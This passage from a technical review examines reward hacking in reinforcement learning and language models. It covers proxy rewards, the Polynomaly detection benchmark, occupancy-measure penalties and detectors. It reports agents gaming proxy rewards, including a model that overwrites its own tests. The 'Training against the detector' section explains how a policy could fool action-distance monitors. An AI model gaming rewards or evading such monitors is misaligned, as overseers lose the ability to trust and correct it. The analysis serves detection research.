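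Correlation still gave some warning of reward hacking. In their appendix, Pan and colleagues report that the pairs with the highest correlations showed no hacking, while those with negative correlations showed the most. Among the four environments they discuss in the main text, only the velocity proxy in the merge network, their main illustration of a phase transition, had a negative correlation. The evidence that hacking can occur despite a positive correlation must therefore come from the other pairs. The estimates are also imprecise. With 30 rollouts, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73.

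A correlation also depends on the behavior used to measure it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) examined the same velocity proxy with the self-driving cars following a standard model of human driving, and found a clear positive correlation between average speed and short commutes. They compared individual moments of driving, whereas Pan and colleagues compared whole rollouts, so the two measurements needn't agree. Still, the difference makes sense, because human drivers rarely stop on a ramp to keep highway traffic moving.

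Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a definition. They start from a base policy, which represents ordinary behavior in the domain. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. The definition does not limit how much the proxy and the true reward may differ in situations that the base policy never reaches but a policy in training can reach.

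The definition also sets a clearer standard for harm. Pan and colleagues compared large policies mainly with smaller ones, so a fall in their curves shows that a larger policy is worse than a smaller one, but not that it is worse than no trained policy at all. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, and in all three the true reward ended up below that of the base policy. In traffic, the self-driving cars would have done better by imitating the human drivers around them. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards also broke down, whereas Pan and colleagues had measured only a modest decline.

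A proxy that is wrong in only a few situations can correlate well with the true reward until a policy learns to reach those situations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a repair based on this idea in Pan and colleagues' environments. The method trains a policy on the proxy and pairs its rollouts with those of a reference policy. A simulated judge chooses the better rollout of each pair, and a network learns from these choices a correction to add to the proxy. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward in the rejected rollout over raising it in the chosen one.

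Repairing the proxies led to good policies with substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. This suggests that the flaws were narrow but doesn't prove it, because a method that favors small corrections could also succeed when larger ones would work as well.

### Seeds, network sizes and replications

Pan and colleagues do not state, in the paper or its appendix, how many seeds they used for each network size. For the policies they later assembled for anomaly detection, they estimated each policy's true reward from 5 to 32 rollouts. Averaging over rollouts makes the estimate for one network more reliable, but it can't show whether another network of the same size would behave the same way. If only one of three large traffic policies had stopped on the ramp, a single-seed sweep could have recorded either a sharp drop or no drop, depending on which policy it included.

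The number of network sizes matters too, since a few networks spread over two to four orders of magnitude leave wide gaps in the curve. Pan and colleagues marked the transitions on their plots by eye and gave no numerical rule for how steep a fall must be to count as one. They also chose the learning rates themselves instead of taking them from the simulators' existing code. A learning rate that suits one network can be poor for another, so part of what looks like a lack of capability in a small or large network may be poor tuning.

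Anyone can check why stopped cars raise the velocity proxy, and early restrictions and heavier insulin use also make sense under their proxies. These explanations make it credible that the agents were exploiting the proxies and less likely that the whole pattern is noise, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the exploits appeared at a critical size.

Later work confirms that the proxies are harmful but does not repeat the sweep over network sizes. Laidlaw and colleagues' policies performed worse than their base policies after training on the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts training from those base policies instead of from random networks, in the same three simulators, and uses PPO throughout. It therefore tests what happens when a competent policy continues to train on a flawed reward. Its proxy in the glucose simulator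 is the patient's expected cost, which Pan and colleagues used as the true reward, so even a clear result there could not confirm their original finding that larger policies overspend on insulin.

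## Flagging bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues also built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to test whether a detector can recognize a harmful policy without access to the true reward. The detector receives a trusted policy and a set of unknown policies, and must decide which unknown policies are problematic. An engineer could run such a detector on a newly trained policy before letting it control real traffic.

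Pan and colleagues chose small and medium-sized networks as the trusted policies because small networks in their experiments had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking the proxy.

The unknown policies come from training networks of different sizes in the traffic and epidemic simulators. One member of the team compared their average true rewards and labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. The remaining 74 policies form five subtasks:

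| Subtask | Flaw in the proxy | Policies | Problematic | Units per hidden layer of the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | Small penalty for acceleration | 10 | 7 | 96, 96 |
| Merge, scope | Velocity only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 16, 16 |
| Merge, ontological | Velocity instead of commute time | 23 | 7 | 4 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | Small penalty for lane changes | 12 | 9 | 64, 64 |
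| COVID-19, ontological | No political costs | 13 | 6 | 16, 16 |

The benchmark's statistics list only the road network and the type of flaw, not the specific proxy. The traffic simulator has two misweighted proxies, and lane changes matter mainly in the bottleneck, so the merge subtask presumably uses the acceleration proxy.

### From rollouts to an anomaly score

Pan and colleagues supply three simple detectors as baselines. All three measure how differently the two policies would act in the same situation:

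1. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the epidemic simulator.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the epidemic, record the state and the probability that the unknown policy gives to each action.
3. Give the same state to the trusted policy and record its probabilities.
4. Compute the distance between the two probability distributions.
5. Take either the mean of all these distances or their range, which is the largest minus the smallest. The result is the policy's anomaly score.

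A traffic rollout lasts 270 steps and an epidemic rollout lasts 200, so a score is computed from 135 comparisons in traffic and 6,400 in the epidemic.

Only the unknown policy acts in the simulator. If it has stopped a car on the ramp, the trusted policy receives the state of a stopped car, which may have been rare in its training. People have checked how the trusted policy behaves in the states it normally reaches, but its output in unfamiliar states may be a poor guide to sensible driving.

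The detectors use two distances. Let P and Q be the action distributions of the unknown and the trusted policy, and let M = ½(P + Q) be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Hellinger distance, as Pan and colleagues define it, is

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²,

where the sum runs over all actions a. For continuous actions, such as accelerations, an integral replaces the sum. Textbooks usually take the square root of this quantity. The root would not change which of two steps shows the larger difference, but it could change which of two policies has the larger mean or range.

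Plain KL divergence would be awkward here because KL(P‖Q) is infinite if the unknown policy P might take an action to which the trusted policy Q gives zero probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, and the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 1. Both are zero if the policies agree completely, and neither depends on which policy comes first.

Suppose infections are low, and each policy must raise, keep or lower the level of social distancing. The unknown policy chooses these actions with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the trusted policy with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Their average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

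- KL(P‖M) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.39 + 0 − 0.14 = 0.25. By symmetry KL(Q‖M) is the same, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.25 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.
- The square roots of 0.7 and 0.1 are about 0.837 and 0.316, and they differ by 0.520. The squared Hellinger distance is therefore ½(0.520² + 0 + 0.520²) ≈ 0.27.

### Mean or range

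The choice between mean and range can reverse the ranking of two policies. Here are two invented policies, each compared with the trusted policy at five steps:

| Policy | Distances at the five steps | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sudden | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The steady policy is more suspect when judged by the mean, and the sudden one is more suspect when judged by the range. Neither ranking is right in general. The steady policy might just drive a little faster than the trusted one, while the sudden policy might do something disastrous at the fifth step. But a detector based on the range would give the lowest possible anomaly score to a policy that differs from the trusted one by 0.6 at every step, because its range would be zero.

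### How the detectors scored

Pan and colleagues report each detector's AUROC and best F-1 score, listed in that order in each cell. F-1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, and recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. The last column, added here, gives the F-1 score for flagging every policy, calculated from the counts above.

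| Subtask | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 81.0%, 0.824 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 76.2%, 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, scope | 74.6%, 0.818 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 57.1%, 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Merge, ontological | 52.7%, 0.583 | 55.4%, 0.646 | 71.4%, 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9%, 0.900 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 74.1%, 0.857 | 0.857 |
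| COVID-19, ontological | 45.2%, 0.706 | 59.5%, 0.750 | 88.1%, 0.923 | 0.632 |

Every detector has an AUROC below 60% on at least one subtask. The detectors differ most in the epidemic simulator, where mean Jensen-Shannon did slightly worse than guessing while range Hellinger reached 88.1%. Most of that gap comes from using the range instead of the mean, since mean Hellinger scored only 59.5%.

A plausible explanation is that the harmful epidemic policies differ from the trusted one mainly at a few moments, when they tighten restrictions early. But the range also did better for the velocity proxy, where the same reasoning suggests the mean should work well, because a stopped car differs from a merging one for as long as it stands there. Perhaps the cars drove normally for a while before they stopped, which would produce both small and large distances in the same rollout. Pan and colleagues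 do not explain the pattern, but they conclude that different detectors suit different tasks and that future ones could do better than any of the three.

Averaged over the five subtasks, the AUROC is 68.5% for mean Jensen-Shannon, 71.9% for mean Hellinger and 73.4% for range Hellinger. These averages don't show how hard it is to choose a detector in practice. An engineer could choose range Hellinger knowing that the policy would restrict too early, but would then have little need for a detector.

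### What so few policies can show

Pan and colleagues do not discuss how much of this could be luck, but one can work it out from the counts. In the merge subtask with the misweighted proxy, seven policies are problematic and three are acceptable, which makes 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. An AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of the 21 pairs correctly. One more reversed pair would have lowered the AUROC to 76.2%, so the smallest possible change is almost 5 percentage points.

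A detector that ranked these ten policies at random would get at least 17 pairs right in 11 of the 120 possible arrangements, or about 9% of the time. The 88.1% in the epidemic simulator is harder to attribute to luck, because a random ranking would do that well only about 1% of the time. But it is also one of the highest of 15 scores, and a score that high is more likely to occur by chance in 15 attempts than in one. Guessing could easily produce the 45.2% on the same subtask, so that score is not good evidence that the harmful policies were closer to the trusted one.

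More rollouts would not solve this, because they improve the estimate of each policy's score without adding policies. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests detectors of unusual conditions, handles the problem better. It counts each of its ten independently trained policies as one observation, because episodes from the same policy share that policy's behavior, and resamples the policies 10,000 times to obtain 95% intervals. By this count, each Polynomaly subtask has 10 to 23 observations.

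The F-1 scores need even more caution. Pan and colleagues calculated them by trying every threshold for each detector and keeping the best result. An engineer can't pick the best threshold this way without already knowing which policies are bad. The best threshold also can't score lower than a threshold that flags every policy.

In the merge subtask with the misweighted proxy, flagging all ten policies gives a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, for an F-1 of 2 × 0.7 × 1/(0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.824. All three detectors have this same score, so none had a threshold that did better than flagging everything. Range Hellinger also does no better than that in the scope subtask and the bottleneck. It improves on flagging everything in the epidemic simulator, where it reached an F-1 of 0.923 by flagging all six problematic policies and only one of the seven acceptable ones.

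Two of the F-1 scores do not fit the published counts. With seven problematic policies among 23, no set of flagged policies gives an F-1 of 0.646 or 0.842. A score of 0.842 could be 16/19, for instance, but that would require correctly flagging eight problematic policies. The AUROCs for the same subtask do fit those counts, so the two measures may have been computed on slightly different sets of policies, or the F-1 scores may contain an error. Either way, the F-1 scores for Hellinger distance on this subtask are unreliable.

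### Problematic policies under a harmless proxy

The benchmark appears to conflict with the experiments on network size. In those experiments, the true reward did not fall as networks grew when the proxy penalized acceleration too little. A leftover figure label in Pan and colleagues' appendix, "corr_accel", suggests that the acceleration proxy is their example of a proxy and true reward that are highly correlated and show no hacking. But if the merge subtask uses that proxy, seven of its ten policies are problematic.

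A benchmark can contain problematic policies even when true reward doesn't fall as models become more capable, because the labels compare policies with one another and don't record a trend. Suppose ten networks of increasing size earn steadily more true reward, and the labeler considers only the top three acceptable. True reward would never fall as size increased, but the benchmark would still contain seven problematic policies.

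In that case the bad policies would be the small ones, which would be incompetent rather than hacking the reward. The trusted policy fits this reading because, with two layers of 96 units, it is the largest of the five trusted networks. This isn't proof, though, and the bad policies might instead be isolated failures at several sizes. If they are merely weak, the 81.0% on this subtask measures how well a detector recognizes bad driving in general, which is useful but is little evidence of how well it detects reward hacking.

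In the other four subtasks, the true reward fell as networks grew. A network's parameter count would therefore be a sensible baseline score, since it might rank the policies quite well without comparing any actions. If the action distances could not beat this baseline, they would add nothing to what an engineer already knows about the network.

### Improvements also look unusual

The trusted policy is acceptable but not optimal, so a better policy must act differently from it somewhere. Suppose the trusted traffic policy brakes late, and a new one slows down early for congestion. The new policy may save everyone time, but its distance from the trusted policy will be large whenever traffic builds up. The distance alone can't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one of the same size.

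This is a serious limitation if an engineer rejects every flagged policy, since only policies that act much like the trusted one would remain. It matters less if the engineer first inspects the states with the largest distances and judges whether the new actions make sense. The time spent inspecting false alarms depends on the share of flagged policies that are good. That share can't be estimated for real use from Polynomaly, because about half of its policies are bad.

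A related concern is that only one person labeled the policies. Relying on measured true rewards left less room for opinion than judging behavior by eye, but the labeler still had to choose a cutoff, and there is no way to tell how much other labelers would have disagreed. For *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), three experts labeled 2,156 episodes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.847, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

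Leaving out the ambiguous policies also makes the benchmark easier than real use. A policy that is slightly worse than its peers is hard to classify even with the true reward. Polynomaly does not test detectors on such policies, but an engineer can't exclude them.

The benchmark also assumes that a trusted policy exists. A new domain may not have one, and someone would have to check a policy's behavior without the true reward that Pan and colleagues used. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to look for reward hacking without a trusted policy. The method learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to generate behavior that a learned reward scores highly. A person then labels this behavior. If the person considers it bad, the learned reward was wrong, and the method retrains it before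 any agent acts on it.

In a navigation task with a simulated user, the learned reward identified every unsafe state and the resulting agent never entered one, while agents from competing methods failed 75% of the time. The method requires a person who can judge hypothetical behavior and a fairly accurate model of the environment, whereas Polynomaly's detectors require neither once a trusted policy is available.

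### Small differences that add up

A harmful policy can also stay close to the trusted one at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from their version of the glucose simulator, where the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. One policy acted much like the base policy but tended to give slightly less insulin. Over time, the patient's typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

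In a simplified example, every five minutes the trusted policy gives a fixed small dose with a probability of 50%, and the unknown policy with a probability of 45%. The squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.001 at each step. Over the 288 decisions in a day, however, the patient receives about 130 doses instead of 144, and the shortfall continues every day. The mean distance is tiny and the range is close to zero, so neither detector would raise an alarm. Comparing how often each policy visits particular states would reveal the abnormal glucose levels directly.

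The example also shows that seeing the unknown policy's abnormal states does not make up for the weakness of the distance, because the detector only compares the two policies' actions in those states. If the trusted policy would also give little insulin there, the distance stays small, even though the trusted policy would never have let the patient reach such a state.

### Training against the detector

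Pan and colleagues suggest that engineers could add a detector to the training objective, so that training removes unwanted behavior instead of just revealing it. They warn that the policy will then be optimized against the detector, just as it is against the proxy reward, so the detector has to withstand exploitation.

The three baselines are easy to exploit in theory. A policy can lower a range-based anomaly score by differing equally from the trusted policy at every step. It can lower a mean-based score by concentrating its bad behavior in a few steps. The squared Hellinger distance is at most 1, so a single drastic action in a 200-day epidemic rollout adds at most 1/200 = 0.005 to the mean. A policy could also seek out unfamiliar states in which the trusted policy would also choose the harmful action.

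Laidlaw and colleagues' training experiments provide some evidence of what happens in practice. Besides training policies on the proxies alone, they trained others while penalizing the KL divergence between the policy's action distribution and that of a base policy. This is a different distance from those in Polynomaly, but it also compares actions in the states that the new policy reaches. The median true rewards over five seeds, with the best of several penalty strengths, were:

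| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with action penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three simulators, so optimizing against an action distance does not always defeat it. However, the trained policy clearly improved on the base policy only in traffic. In the other two simulators, the differences are no larger than the standard deviation between seeds, so an engineer could have simply kept the base policy. The comparison also favors the penalty, because choosing its best strength required the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distances can provide a general guarantee of improvement.

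### Later detectors and other benchmarks

No later detector appears to have been tested on Polynomaly. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the simulators, but to prevent reward hacking rather than detect it. It is therefore unknown whether a better detector would score highly on all five subtasks, or whether the benchmark is too small to tell.

Research on detection has largely moved to language models, where a detector reads a transcript instead of comparing two policies' action probabilities. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking in language models. Most of the combined rows are multiple-choice questions, but in the main test, six language models classified 5,021 free-form outputs as hacking or clean. The best AUROC was 96.2%, but the four strongest models that covered all the sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate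 on long transcripts of models using tools than on the other outputs.

These AUROCs aren't comparable with those in Polynomaly, because a transcript in which a model overwrites its own tests contains much more direct evidence than a list of accelerations. The sample is also far larger, so a few pairs can't change the result much. But Quan and colleagues point out that pooling data can make a detector look better because it separates obvious hacks in one source from obviously clean answers in another. Pooling can also make a detector look worse, as with GPT-5 Nano, the weakest of the six, which had a pooled AUROC of 81.7% but averaged 85.7% within the individual sources.

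Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested language models as detectors on TRACE, a set of 517 human-verified transcripts from coding environments. The models recognized hacks better when they could contrast a transcript with others than when they judged it alone. This resembles the use of a trusted policy, except that the detector reads the other transcripts and doesn't have to reduce the difference to a single distance.

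## Comparing the states a policy visits with those of a reference policy

Polynomaly's detectors compare what two policies would do in the same state. Another approach compares how often the policies visit each state, using their occupancy measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, used this comparison as a training penalty and tested it as a detector. They later revised the paper as *Correlated Proxies*, adding their definition of reward hacking and a theorem on when a higher proxy reward guarantees a higher true reward.

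Their example of how action distances mislead is a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. To put numbers on it, say that a drive is a long descent of 1,000 steps. At each step, the reference policy swerves over the edge with a probability of 0.001%. Otherwise it holds its speed with either the brake or a low gear, each half of the time. Two other policies differ from it in one respect each:

| Policy | Action KL divergence per step on the road | Drives that end in a crash | Share of steps spent below the cliff |
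|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Swerves with a probability of 0.2% | 0.009 | 86% | 57% |
| Uses only the brake | 0.69 | 1% | 0.5% |

Comparing actions makes the harmless policy look about 80 times as suspect as the deadly one. But the harmless policy is identical to the reference policy in the states it visits, while the deadly one spends most of its time somewhere the reference policy almost never goes.

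An occupancy measure can count either states alone or state-action pairs, and only the state measure ignores the harmless change in braking. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two state-action measures equals the divergence between their state measures plus the average divergence between the policies' action distributions. A state-action comparison therefore detects the crashes but also flags the harmless braking.

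### How much a policy can lose

The first version of the paper relies on a bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their visit frequencies. This holds for every reward function, including a true reward that nobody can write down. For example, if the frequencies differ by 0.1 in total, the new policy's average reward is at most 0.1 below the reference policy's.

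The corresponding bound for action distances is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Laidlaw and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in all their simulators, so the factor is 100. An action penalty strict enough to give the same guarantee might prevent the policy from improving.

The simple bound limits the damage but doesn't use the proxy at all. The theorem in the revised version does. Let π₀ be the base policy, and let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on its behavior, which the paper's definition of a reasonable proxy requires to be positive. Let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards on the same behavior. For any policy π,

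(J_true(π) − J_true(π₀)) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π₀)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The second is a deduction that grows as the correlation weakens and as π moves away from π₀. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures this movement:

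χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ₀)² / μ₀,

where μ_π and μ₀ are the visit frequencies of the two policies and the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions.

Suppose the base policy visits ten situations equally often, and the new policy visits five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% each. Then χ² = 10 × 0.04²/0.1 = 0.16. With a correlation of 0.8, the deduction is √(0.36 × 0.16) = 0.24.

- If the proxy reward rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (0.3 − 0.24)/0.8 = 0.075.
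- If the proxy reward rises by only 0.2, the bound is −0.05, so the true reward might fall slightly.

### Why rare states matter so much

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. It then splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much the average remainder can grow when the policy changes, and this limit is the deduction. Any proxy gain beyond it must come from the true reward.

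Even with a correlation of 0.8, the error may be concentrated in one place. If the base policy spends only 0.1% of its time in some state, the error there can be as large as √(0.36/0.001) ≈ 19 standard deviations. A new policy that spends half its time in that state could gain about 9.5 standard deviations of proxy reward from the error alone. The deduction in the theorem is the same size, since χ² is about 249. The KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is only about 2.8, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared.

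A worse proxy has a larger factor 1/r, but its weaker correlation also limits how large the term in brackets can become. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times the square root of χ². This multiple is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.15 for 0.3.

If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. When the base policy follows fixed rules, taking a different action in a state it visits is enough to cause this. Comparing states alone avoids this problem if both rewards depend only on the state. The guaranteed gain can also be zero even though a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such cases for every correlation between 0 and 1.

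Nobody can measure the correlation r without the true reward, so an engineer can't use the theorem to work out how strong a penalty to use. For learned rewards, a lower bound on r is a partial substitute. If the mean squared error of the learned reward on the base policy's behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

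### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

A simulator with continuous positions and speeds has far too many states to count. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell which policy produced a given state and action. Their algorithm, ORPO, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy and collect the states and actions from both.
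2. Train the discriminator to give high scores to the current policy's data and low scores to the base policy's.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward of each state and action, based on its score.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted reward.

This works because the best possible score d is the logarithm of the ratio between the two visit frequencies. If a state makes up 2% of the current policy's visits and 1% of the base policy's, its score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average of d over the current policy's visits is the KL divergence, and the average of eᵈ − 1 over the same visits is the χ² divergence. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the scores matched the exact log ratios for states well.

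The exponential makes χ² hard to estimate because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty for any one state and action, and drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate χ². Training failed with numerical errors when they removed the cap, but making it ten times larger or smaller had little effect. In theory, these measures have a drawback, because the extreme scores belong to the states that the base policy rarely visits, where the proxy may be most wrong.

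### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

The earlier action-penalty results used KL divergence, while the next table compares three chi-squared penalties, each at its best strength. All values are true rewards, and the penalty results are medians over five seeds. The gridworld is a variant of the tomato-watering task. The values for the base policy and for training on the true reward come from the first version of the paper.

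| Environment | Base policy | Action penalty | State penalty | State-action penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −54.3 | −47.5 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The state-action penalty beat the action penalty in every environment, but by very different margins. In glucose, it closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, while the action penalty closed none of it. In traffic, the state-action penalty closed 84% of the gap and the action penalty 73%. Neither kind of occupancy penalty was always better. In the gridworld, both did better than training on the true reward, which means that training on the true reward can't have found the best policy.

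The sweeps over penalty strength also give some evidence of how suddenly hacking sets in. In traffic, a state-action penalty of 0.00001 left the true reward at −54 thousand, and doubling the penalty raised it to −1.35 thousand. The standard deviation between seeds at the doubled penalty was 30 thousand, presumably because the policies from some seeds still hacked the proxy while others had stopped. In the epidemic simulator, doubling the penalty produced a similar jump, from −27 to −11. In the glucose environment, the true reward improved step by step, from −164 to −127, −93, −55 and −47.5 thousand.

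Pan and colleagues found the same division when they varied network size, with jumps in traffic and the epidemic and a gradual change in glucose. Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose proxy rewards saving money instead of improving health, so their result isn't a replication. But the similarity suggests that whether the change is abrupt depends more on the task than on which factor the experimenters vary.

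The first version of the paper proposes a rule for choosing the penalty strength without the true reward, which is to take the strength at which the divergence falls most sharply compared with the next weaker one. With a KL penalty on state-action occupancy, the rule gave −1.25 thousand in traffic and −11.88 in the epidemic, both above the base policy. In glucose it gave −182 thousand, far below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the rule's results as close to the best achievable, which is true in the other environments but not in glucose. With the action penalty, the rule failed in all four environments, giving −55 thousand in traffic, for example.

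They also considered using hindsight to stop training early, when the true reward was highest. Even then, the traffic policy earned only −2.24 thousand, barely more than the base policy. The proxy led to real improvement during almost none of the training. In the epidemic, however, stopping at the best moment earned −9.18, more than any of the penalties did.

### Language models

When a language model answers a prompt once, comparing its actions with those of the reference policy is equivalent to comparing occupancy. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the policy doesn't influence which prompt comes next. For KL divergence, this also holds if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Developers who penalize the KL divergence from the initial model are therefore already penalizing divergence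 in occupancy. The equivalence doesn't extend beyond the text to files or other programs that a model with tools might change.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties based on chi-squared and KL divergence by training a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on a reward model with 70 million parameters. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. At the best strengths, training with either penalty gave almost the same true reward, 16.9 for chi-squared and 16.8 for KL, compared with about 9 at the weakest strength. Chi-squared was more reliable. When another language model compared the answers with those of the base policy, the five chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL runs won 12% to 54% of the time, because one of them hacked the reward.

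### Occupancy as a detector

The first version of the paper also tests divergence directly as an anomaly score. Laidlaw and colleagues divided each training run into ten segments and recorded the policy's divergence from the base policy in each. They counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the base policy. The AUROCs were:

| Environment | Occupancy divergence | Action divergence |
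|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100% | 89% |
| Traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Glucose | 99% | 79% |
| Epidemic | 94% | 82% |

These AUROCs are much higher than most of those on Polynomaly. Changing the distance measure explains only part of the difference. Action divergence also did well here, so the test itself must be easier. Many of the hacking policies were catastrophically bad. Segments of one run also resemble each other, so there are fewer independent cases than segments.

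Another reason for caution is that the runs include those that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with occupancy penalties. A successful penalty produces a policy with low divergence and no hacking, which improves the detector's score. A test on policies trained only on their proxies would be closer to an engineer's situation. It would also show whether occupancy divergence gives false alarms for policies that go to new states because they are better.

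### When the reference policy is weak

Penalizing a policy for visiting different states from the base policy can also discourage it from finding better strategies. In the epidemic simulator, the base policy imitates government strategies and simple hand-written ones. The best penalized policy in the table improved on it by 1.6 points, while training on the true reward improved on it by 9.6. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the base policy is close to optimal and the bound guarantees no loss, the new policy will also be close to optimal. They have no such result for a poor base policy.

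They also tried a method that doesn't need a good reference policy. They trained one policy to hack the proxy, then rewarded a second for visiting different states and actions from the first. In traffic, the second policy earned −1.07 thousand, more than any of the policies trained to stay close to the base policy. But in glucose and the epidemic it earned −93 thousand and −14.2, less than the base policy, so differing from a bad policy isn't enough to make a policy good.

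Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address the case where no high-performing reference policy exists. Their method for repairing proxies uses the reference policy only to supply rollouts for comparison, so the final policy is free to move as far from it as the repaired reward allows. To fit g, the correction added to the proxy, the method minimizes the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary error in predicting which rollout of each pair the judge prefers;
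- a penalty on the square of g for both rollouts, if the original proxy ranked the pair correctly;
- a penalty on the square of g for the preferred rollout only, if the proxy ranked the pair wrongly.

Suppose the proxy gives 22.5 points to a rollout with a stopped car and 20 to one in which the car merges, and the judge prefers the merge. The method assumes that the probability of preferring a rollout is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is its lead in total reward. Under the original proxy, the merge would have a 7.6% chance of being preferred. Subtracting 5 points from the rollout with the stopped car raises this to 92.4%. Adding 5 points to the merge would do the same, but the third term penalizes that. Favoring deductions suits proxies that give too much reward to some bad behavior, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. They weaken the last two terms as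 training proceeds, in case a proxy is wrong in some other way.

The method then trains a new policy on the repaired reward, collects new comparisons and repeats. On Pan and colleagues' environments, it consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives, including other ways of repairing the proxy. But a weak reference policy can still limit what the judge's choices reveal, because comparing two policies won't expose a mistake they both make. An optional step therefore compares other pairs of policies, chosen to differ as much as possible among those that might still be optimal. The judge must also be able to tell which of two complete rollouts is better, which is easy for a simulated judge that knows the true reward but may be hard for a person.

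### Inferring the reward that explains a change

Comparing a language model with an earlier policy can also reveal what it has learned to optimize. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) samples answers from a model before and after training on human feedback, and infers a reward that would explain the difference. This method doesn't require access to the original reward model or the training logs.

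If training maximizes a reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial model, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each answer by e^(R/β), up to a constant for each prompt. One can therefore recover the reward R, up to such a constant, from how much more common an answer has become. An answer that is eight times as common as before has gained β ln 8, or about 2.1β. This is the same log ratio that ORPO's discriminator estimates for states and actions. The method has four stages:

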